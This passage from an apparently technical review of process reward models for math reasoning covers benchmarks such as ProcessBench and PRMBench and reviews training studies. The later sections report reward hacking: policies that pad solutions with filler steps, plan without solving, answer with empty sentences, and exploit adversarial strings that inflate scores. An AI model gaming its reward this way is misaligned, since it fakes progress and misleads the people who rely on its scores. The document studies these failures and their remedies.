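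PRMs also did badly on solutions with a trace error, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench examples. Lee and colleagues treat these as solutions in which the policy recovered from a mistake. Some may instead be lucky answers from unsound reasoning. PRMs are trained to reject those, but the test counts the rejection as an error because it checks only final answers. The ORMs' judgments didn't depend on the final answer alone, since their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions.

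Faulty step labels are another likely cause. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in PRM800K, the one-pass PRM got much worse, but the generative PRM hardly changed. The generative PRM's difficulty came from how its training data was filtered. As with ThinkPRM, the researchers kept a written check for training only if all its verdicts matched the step labels. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, a check passes this filter 77% of the time for a 5-step solution but only 21% of the time for a 30-step one. The filter therefore removed most of the long solutions, leaving few training examples of the kind the PRM later had to judge.

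Lee and colleagues tried better labels and a looser filter, but neither brought the lengths of the training examples much closer to those in the test, and accuracy didn't improve. It is therefore still unclear whether a generative PRM trained on enough long examples would catch up.

### Long chains of thought

Voting alone can improve a reasoning model's accuracy a great deal. It raised R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, so choosing answers with a PRM would have to exceed 86.7% to be useful.

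Few studies test this directly. Liu, Gao and colleagues applied their best PRM methods to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions. The model then solved 25 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (83.3%), up from 19 (63.3%). They didn't report a result for voting with this model, so the extra samples could account for much of the gain.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wide beams work poorly for such models. The accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply when the beam was wider than two, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from widening it. The comparison with perplexity showed that wide beams can fail because of the score that guides them, so these results are stronger evidence against beam search on these models than against PRMs. These models may also need less external scoring. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Feng and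 colleagues in which reinforcement learning gave language models some ability to score their own steps.

### When a PRM is worth its cost

A one-pass PRM is a reasonable choice for mathematics with short solutions and clean step labels. Once trained, it takes no more compute to run than a one-pass ORM. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.0005 seconds per solution for both. Step labels are therefore the main extra requirement, and a developer who can download a suitable PRM doesn't need to collect them.

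For long solutions, mixed subjects or doubtful labels, the evidence favours an ORM. Lee and colleagues recommend the generative version if there is enough compute. With ten checks per solution, their generative ORM took 0.057 seconds, over a hundred times as long as the one-pass models. Their generative PRM stops at the first error it finds, so it took about half as long but can miss a later correction. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly find that PRMs are often more effective for selection when reliable step scores are available.

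Beam search makes the most sense when the policy is small but occasionally solves the problems, the compute budget is modest, and the PRM was trained on similar solutions. With a strong policy or a large budget, sampling whole solutions and using weighted voting is usually better.

A PRM's accuracy at judging steps only roughly predicts how well it will pick answers. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that PRMs that judged steps better generally led to better answers on MATH, but Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that such accuracy may not carry over to selection or search. The safest check is to run the PRM on the intended policy's solutions to problems with known answers and compare the accuracy of its picks with that of majority voting. The test needs many problems, because an accuracy of about 87% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is more than the PRM's lead over voting in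 Cinquin and colleagues' experiment.

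## Can process reward models find the wrong step?

A PRM can pick right answers without identifying wrong steps. It may only have learned what successful solutions usually look like, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their small verifiers. To test whether a PRM can find errors, researchers need solutions in which someone has already marked the mistakes.

### ProcessBench

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and had people mark the first wrong step in each. GSM8K problems account for 400 of the solutions, and MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, account for 1,000 each. Before the marking, a language model divided the solutions into steps of similar size, because some of the twelve models used blank lines constantly and others hardly at all.

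The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and, unlike OpenAI's labellers, could see a worked solution to each problem. Three people checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three people gave the same verdict. Those were presumably the hardest to judge, so the benchmark is probably easier than the work a PRM would do in practice.

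A model taking the test must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Later steps don't count, because it is debatable whether valid algebra on a wrong number is itself correct. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The benchmark's score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

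The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, which stays close to the lower of the two. One PRM accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these is 49.5, but the F1 score is 7.7. A model that accepts every solution or rejects every solution gets 0.

Half of the solutions have a correct final answer. The annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of these for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM that only recognised correct final answers would therefore accept many flawed solutions on the harder sets.

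### Trained PRMs against prompted models

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with general language models prompted to check each solution paragraph by paragraph. The table shows the average F1 over the four sets.

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted | 19.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained as a PRM on PRM800K | 56.5 |
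| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |

The best prompted models beat every PRM, but they were much larger or had learned to reason at length. PRM training still teaches a small model to find errors. The two Qwen2.5-Math rows show versions of the same starting model, and training on human step labels nearly tripled its score, even though the prompted version voted over eight attempts.

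The PRMs' benchmark scores fell more on hard problems. Skywork's fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini's fell from 93.2 to 82.4. Part of Skywork's drop may come from how the researchers classified steps. They called a step wrong if Skywork scored it below a cut-off, and chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on GSM8K, but it considers the change in score from one step to the next as well. That suits a value model, in which an error should appear as a sudden fall in score.

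Later verifiers have narrowed the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 and the verifier of Fan and colleagues scores 85.2, but both are still below o1-mini's score from 2024. General models have become much better at mathematics since then, so prompting a current one would probably work even better, though it would take much more compute per solution than a one-pass PRM.

Progress with cheap labels has been slower. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score more than a year after its release, and a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. A PRM trained on rollout labels averaged only 27.7 in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) had more success by distilling a language model's ability to judge. Its PRM beat the same model prompted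 as a judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. Both were generally worse at finding errors than at recognising sound solutions.

PRMs for problems with images have a similar weakness. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a standard PRM got an F1 of 59.8 on 26,950 human-labelled steps from such problems. This F1 is for judging individual steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

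### Labels from rollouts, a judging model and people

Zhang and colleagues investigated why so many PRMs did badly on ProcessBench. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources, then tested how well each one located errors and how well it chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
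|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72B language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels detected errors best, despite having the fewest training solutions. Those solutions covered only MATH problems, yet it also did best on the olympiad sets. Rollout and judge labels can be compared more directly because they were applied to the same solutions. On GSM8K, the rollout-trained PRM scored higher, at 74.0 against 60.9. On OlympiadBench, it found the error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones, compared with 24.7% and 97.1% for the judge-trained PRM. This result would be expected if completers often fail after a correct step on a hard problem, which would train the PRM to mark correct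 steps as wrong on such problems.

The researchers then combined the two methods through consensus filtering, keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore shortens training but doesn't reduce labelling, because both methods still have to process every solution.

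Filtering also affected whether hard or soft labels worked better. On 3 million unfiltered solutions, the two did about equally well. On the 1.5 million that passed the filter, hard labels did much better, whereas Luo and colleagues had got better results from soft ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the line between right and wrong. The judge presumably also removes many of the wrong steps that hard labels mark as correct. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one of eight rollouts to succeed before labeling a step correct, and results got steadily worse as they raised the threshold.

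This work produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Many of the same people at Alibaba also built ProcessBench, so the PRM's lead on that benchmark would be more convincing if another group's test supported it.

### Why best-of-N favours a lenient PRM

In the table of label sources, the PRM with human labels was the best at finding errors but one of the worst at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the best-of-N test, which checks only the final answer. Suppose a policy writes two solutions to the pencil problem. The first is the solution with two false lines that ends in the correct answer, 18. The second has a true line, 3 × 8 = 24, and then a false one, 24 − 6 = 16. If a PRM gives 0.9 to true lines and 0.1 to false ones, multiplying the line scores gives 0.01 for the first solution and 0.09 for the second. The PRM therefore selects the second solution, and the test counts this as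 a failure because 16 is wrong. A PRM that missed both false lines and selected the first solution would pass.

This matters in practice only if PRMs overlook such lines. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a trace error, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often several PRMs located the error. Their averages give the 7 GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 Omni-MATH cases, so the table below converts their percentages into counts.

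| PRM | Trace errors located, out of 521 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 19 (4%) |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 73 (14%) |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 86 (17%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 342 (66%) |

As suspected, most of these PRMs' scores seem to depend mainly on the final answer. The Qwen PRMs are an exception, and they also chose answers better than the others. The 7-billion-parameter version got 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. A PRM can do well in this test without being lenient, though leniency can help a weak one.

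Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each PRM put its lowest score. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork and two implicit PRMs, it fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Taking the minimum or product of the step scores then makes the last step, which usually contains the answer, decisive. The researchers conclude that optimising for best-of-N turns PRMs into ORMs, but they compared finished models rather than following one model as it changed. Math-Shepherd's low final scores may also simply reflect its training labels, which estimate the chance of success, and that chance is naturally lowest at the end of a failed solution.

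An ORM can locate errors to some extent, even without training on step labels. Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter ORM longer and longer portions of each solution, and it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, though the ORM was ten times larger.

### Which errors get through

Unlike ProcessBench, which treats all errors alike, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted errors of each kind into correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the changes valid. The score combines F1 for correct steps with F1 for wrong ones, and random guessing scores 50.

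| What is wrong with the step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unnecessary | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| It argues in a circle | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| It contradicts known facts | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| It contradicts another step | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| It uses a rule that doesn't apply here | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| It states a falsehood with great confidence | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
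| It leaves out a necessary condition | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| It is subtly false but looks right | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Nothing (an alternative correct solution) | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The PRM and the prompted model are almost level overall. Much of the PRM's deficit comes from unnecessary steps. These steps are true, so training a PRM to judge correctness doesn't teach it to reject them, whereas a prompt can specify that redundancy counts as an error. Missing conditions are a more serious weakness, because both models score 21 points below people. A step that omits a condition may contain no false statement, so the checker has to notice the omission. PRMBench is also the independent test of the Qwen PRMs, and the larger one had the highest overall score of the 14 open PRMs that Song and colleagues tested.

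Several other PRMs accepted almost every step, including most of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the wrong ones, and an RLHFlow PRM correctly judged 95.0% and 13.0%. The prompted commercial models found early and late errors about equally well, but Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B found late errors more easily. This limits the use of such PRMs in search, where it is most important to catch an error soon after it happens.

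Song and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and best-of-8 accuracy, but they compared seven PRMs whose best-of-8 results all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%. Almost no benchmark could have predicted the order of results that close, so the finding supports Zhang and colleagues less strongly than it appears to.

### Taking the question away

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined what reward models base their scores on by removing or altering parts of the input and measuring how much the score changed. They tested open PRMs and an ORM from two developers, and used the PRM's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution.

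Deleting the question changed the scores least. Replacing its numbers with random ones, or pairing the solution with a different question, changed them more. Deleting all the steps and leaving only the answer generally changed them most, though on GSM8K the random numbers had the largest effect. The researchers then had the reward models choose among eight solutions using the altered input. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems.

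| What the reward model received | Skywork PRM, 7B policy | RLHFlow PRM, 1B policy | RLHFlow ORM, 1B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.7 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 65.8 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| No first half of the solution | 66.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| No second half of the solution | 64.3 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| A different problem's question | 64.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| (One solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

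Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a text is consistent with itself, not whether the solution follows from the question. The results show that a reward model can provide most of the benefit of selection without the question. They don't show that it ignores the question when present, because giving it the wrong question eliminated the whole benefit. A solution also usually repeats the quantities it needs, so a checker can still test the arithmetic when the question is missing. For the RLHFlow models, deleting the question removed roughly a quarter of the gain from selection, more than the paper's phrase "minor performance degradation" suggests.

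The practical danger is that a reward model that relies on internal consistency would give a high score to a solution that misreads the question and then reasons flawlessly. The experiment didn't test this directly, since the researchers never inserted an error into a solution. It also didn't include the Qwen PRMs, which are much better at locating errors than the ones tested.

### Reasoning that goes wrong and recovers

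These tests use mostly short, tidy solutions. The average solution in ProcessBench has between five and nine steps, and ordinary chat models wrote them. A reasoning model such as R1 might write this instead:

- 3 × 8 = 26
- Wait, that should be 24.
- 24 − 6 = 18

The first line is false but does no harm. Under ProcessBench's rule, the solution is flawed from that line on, and a PRM that takes the minimum of its step scores would reject it. Some evaluations also count every step after the first error as wrong, which here would include the correction. "Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information" does this but notes that the assumption may not match how reasoning develops. Accepting the false line is also a problem, because the same line would lead to a wrong answer if the policy never corrected it. A PRM that scores each line as it appears has to score the false line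 before the policy has either corrected it or failed to.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, built a PRM for the traces of reasoning models, which usually contain a long, disorderly train of thought followed by a clean final response. Most earlier PRMs had learned only from text like the response. To show this mismatch, the researchers used PRMs to select the best 1,000 of 59,000 traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the selection. The model scored 77.0% on 500 MATH problems when the traces were selected by using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score the train of thought, 77.8% when it was used to score only the final response, and 78.8% when people chose the traces.

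For each step of the train of thought, their training target combines three scores:

- the similarity in meaning between the step and the corresponding step of the final response
- a judgement of the step's logic by a strong language model such as GPT-4o, which can see the final response
- how well the step connects to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces

Another score covers the whole trace. A language model extracts the trace's general strategy, a policy attempts the problem several times using that strategy, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. This rewards a sound plan even if the trace includes some false starts.

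The similarity score is a crude measure of error. It gives almost the same result for "3 × 8 = 26" and "3 × 8 = 24" because their subject is nearly identical, and it may give a low score to a sensible attempt that uses a different method from the final response. It also assumes that the train of thought and the response have the same number of steps. Only the language model's judgement tests whether a step is right, but the formula gives most weight to the highest of the three scores, so a good similarity score can partly offset a bad judgement.

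ReasonFlux-PRM was nevertheless useful for training. A model fine-tuned on traces selected by its 7-billion-parameter version scored 84.8% on MATH, 6 points higher than with traces chosen by people. Zou and colleagues also added its scores to the answer reward in GRPO. With this combined reward, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's solutions reached 54.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.2% with the answer reward alone and 51.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. These results show that the scores help produce better policies, but not that the PRM can tell a harmful error from one that the model later corrects.

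Testing this would require people to mark which errors in a long trace harmed the result. Agent Error Bench, described in *GPRM* (2026), is a partial version of such a test for software agents. The task is to find the earliest "critical" error in a run.

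## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

ProcessBench measures a PRM's errors on a fixed set of solutions, but a policy trained on the PRM's scores soon stops writing solutions like those. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as a reason for dropping PRMs but published no measurements of it. Measurements from other groups show how training on PRM scores fails and how far some fairly simple changes can delay or limit the failure.

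### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers first studied the problem in chat models trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to compare a learned reward with the true one at many points during optimisation. Because this would have taken a great deal of human judging, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained "proxy" reward models on its preferences. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, so that they can't fully capture its preferences, just as no reward model fully captures what people want. Gao et al. then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

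The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This second stage is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the original policy's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold score as rising with the square root of this distance and then declining. On a square-root curve, the first quarter of the distance brings half of the improvement.

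Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both over-optimised the proxy, though reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point for the same effect. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original, as GRPO also does, raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Developers therefore can't rely on this penalty to make a flawed reward safe.

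These experiments gave one score to each response. A PRM gives many, which adds a second way to raise the total.

### Why summed step scores invite padding

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards in a solution. If a PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, every extra step raises that sum.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
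| 5 steps at 0.9 and 5 at 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

The last solution has five steps that the PRM considers probably wrong, and its sum is still higher than that of the first.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw a policy exploit this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using rewards from both an answer checker and a PRM trained on hard rollout labels, as in Math-Shepherd. A right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, so six filler steps scored at 0.9 each were worth 5.4 points, more than the reward for a right answer.

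In one sample, the policy had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It did no arithmetic and wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored above 0.9. It then added fragments such as "Step nothing", which scored below 0.2 but still raised the total, which reached 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the sample must have had more than 140 steps. As the solutions grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

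| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 |
| Answer checker | 30.6 |
| Answer checker and ORM | 30.6 |
| Answer checker and PRM | 11.2 |
| Answer checker and PRM with normalised scores | 12.4 |
| Answer checker and PRM with both remedies described below | 31.4 |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the data, and the policy got worse after that. Normalising the PRM's scores, as DeepSeekMath does, only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. The ORM neither helped nor harmed the policy. It presumably did no harm because it gives one score per solution, so the policy can't raise its reward by adding needless steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that an ORM adds no information when the checker's result is already available.

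### Clipping and differences

The first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

A good step then gets 0 and a bad one gets a negative score, so padding can't raise the total. The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step instead keeps its full score, and the last gets 0 because the checker's reward already covers the end of the solution. The table applies each remedy to a four-step solution, with a threshold of 0.8.

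| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta | Delta rewards from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

For any step except the last, Delta makes the rewards from that step onward add up to the step's own PRM score (last column). Later steps can't change this total, so adding steps doesn't increase the reward. The whole solution receives the score of its first step, which is at most 1, plus the 5 points for a right answer.

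Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order, so it rewards a step for having a high score rather than for the rise in value it causes. Delta also lacks shaping's guarantee, because the total reward depends on the first step and a policy can gain a little by writing an opening that the PRM scores highly.

Used separately, Clip gave 30.3% and Delta 30.7%, about the same as the checker alone. Applying Clip and then Delta gave 31.4%. The combination also helped five other Qwen models, with one exception on one measure, but the gains were small for strong models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH when it always chose its most likely next token. The remedies clearly prevent the damage, but these results are weaker evidence that the PRM is worth including when a checker is available.

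Two simpler fixes, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, were unreliable because both could still favour padding over the correct solution on artificially padded solutions. Clip also creates a new incentive to use few steps, since further steps can lower a solution's total but never raise it. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues report that studies have found policies exploiting reward models by writing many unnecessary steps or hardly any.

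### Replacing the sum with the minimum

People who use a PRM to choose among solutions often score each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose training the policy on the same quantity. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a total reward equal to the worst score, and gives later steps nothing. If step $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the total from step $t$ on is

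$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) \text{ if } t \le w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ if } t > w.$$

Their PRM can give negative scores to wrong steps. Here is an invented solution with a mistake in the third step:

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The sum gives the wrong step a positive total because a good step follows it, and gives the opening the most credit. PURE instead penalises the mistake and the steps that led to it. In practice, it multiplies each score by a weight that grows quickly as the score falls, so the worst step gets nearly all the weight and the rest of the training code stays the same.

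Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared rewards from the PRM alone, from an answer checker alone, and from the PRM on every problem plus the checker on a random tenth. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Checker only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
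|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

With summed rewards, by contrast, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and accuracy had fallen to about 30% by step 80. Including the checker's rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. The runs that used PURE also matched the checker-only run's accuracy in about 30% as many updates, which supports the credit-assignment argument.

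The combined reward's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine-tenths of it comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. The leads for the other two policies are smaller, at 3.8 and 2.7 points, but they don't depend on AMC 2023.

The figures for the PRM alone also come from the best saved version of each policy. In the run shown for PURE, the policy's accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM reward was still rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every experiment that used only the PRM. They could pick a version from before the fall because they had the correct answers. A developer who had only the PRM's scores would have missed the fall, because those scores were still improving.

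### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. With summed rewards, the policy learned to discuss a problem without solving it. In one example, it lists seven stages for evaluating a trigonometric expression, each with a sensible heading, but never substitutes a number. The PRM gave high scores to planning steps like these, so summing the scores rewarded the policy for writing more of them.

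The policy also learned to write its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the program used to separate steps. This happened when the researchers compared each reward with the average reward per step in the other solutions, which penalised solutions with many steps. Comparing rewards at the token level removed that bias.

The last kind was the most common, and changing the formula didn't prevent it. The policy answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A harmless opening remark contains no mistake, and a one-pass PRM scores each step from the text so far, so the score can't reflect that nothing will follow. Using the minimum step score doesn't help, because the only step scores well. An answer checker does help, since an empty answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues think a generative verifier might also detect such a response, but they didn't test one.

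### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give striking examples of PRM hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. In one run, the reward was the score that the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM gave the last step. In another, it was the lowest score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave any step.

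| PRM | PRM reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1.0 within 100 updates | 0% |

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it can't contain a mathematical error. This was the most common failure Cheng and colleagues had found, and here it occurred with a PRM that was much better at locating errors. Training a PRM to find the first mistake doesn't teach it to reject empty solutions.

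The policy trained on the Skywork PRM still wrote long solutions. To find out how much of the higher reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style.

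The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because rephrasing preserves the mathematical content, including errors that the PRM scores highly. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed, so most of the remaining gain probably didn't come from better reasoning either.

The rephrasing result is surprising because rewording had little effect on ordinary solutions elsewhere in the study. Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by altering solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four alterations change only the presentation, such as rewording a step or making it longer. The others should lower the score, for example by pairing the solution with a different question or inserting a false assumption. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from both a larger Skywork PRM and the Qwen PRM by less than 0.1 in most cases,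 while rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their scores by 0.17. The policy seems to have found wording that the PRM overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain, although the PRMs in the two tests differed in size. A PRM can therefore pass a test on existing text and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

The benchmark's results for altered reasoning are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that Skywork reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question and that Qwen largely fails to. In the appendix, however, Qwen's average penalty for this is larger than Skywork's, at 0.32 against 0.20. The appendix also lists an average penalty of 0.78 from Qwen for false assumptions, but according to a nearby caption, Qwen misses them. The paper supports the general point that both PRMs let some corrupted solutions through, but it doesn't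 establish which PRM misses which corruption.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. The best strings raised the small Skywork PRM's average from 0.24 to 0.95. They had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and none of them raised the Qwen PRM's average. Yet the Qwen PRM was the one whose reward reached 1.0 with an empty sentence, so a PRM's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist exploitation by a model trained against it.

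### How far the result generalises

The training experiment tested the PRMs under nearly the worst possible conditions. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so 3–4% accuracy is about one problem. A policy that can't reach right answers can raise its reward only in other ways. The experiment shows that ordinary training finds such ways quickly, but not what a policy would do if it could also raise its reward by reasoning better.

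In *Stop Summation*, three policies started with 33% to 40% accuracy, and training on the PRM alone improved each by 7 to 10 points before the failures began. This is some evidence that a policy learns from real improvements when it can produce them, but eventually exploits the PRM.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained without an outcome reward, and an answer checker would have given the empty sentence a 0. They recommend combining process supervision with a check of the outcome. Their claim that PRMs work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers goes further than the evidence, because the Qwen PRM locates many errors on ProcessBench, which it could hardly do by judging fluency alone. The empty sentence shows a narrower defect, that the PRM checks for errors but not for progress.

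### Letting the outcome control the step reward

If a checker is available, the training program can consult it first and use the PRM only where the checker has nothing to teach. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, apply this idea to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of samples that all fail. For each problem, their program works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, and the checker marks them.
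2. If some are right and some wrong, the program uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If all eight are right, there is no update from the rewards.
4. If all eight are wrong, the PRM scores every step. Each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the program compares this with the average over all steps in the group.

All-wrong groups are common. After one pass of ordinary GRPO over the training data, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy still failed every attempt on 39.9% of the MATH problems and 78.2% of a harder set.

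The table shows that policy's accuracy after training with different rewards. The two versions without the gate used the PRM on every problem and never used the checker.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH 500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
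| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

The gate provides most of the protection. Adding it to the product method raised the GSM8K score from 31.2% to 71.0%. Even without the gate, VeriGate's way of assigning credit to steps was much safer than the product method.

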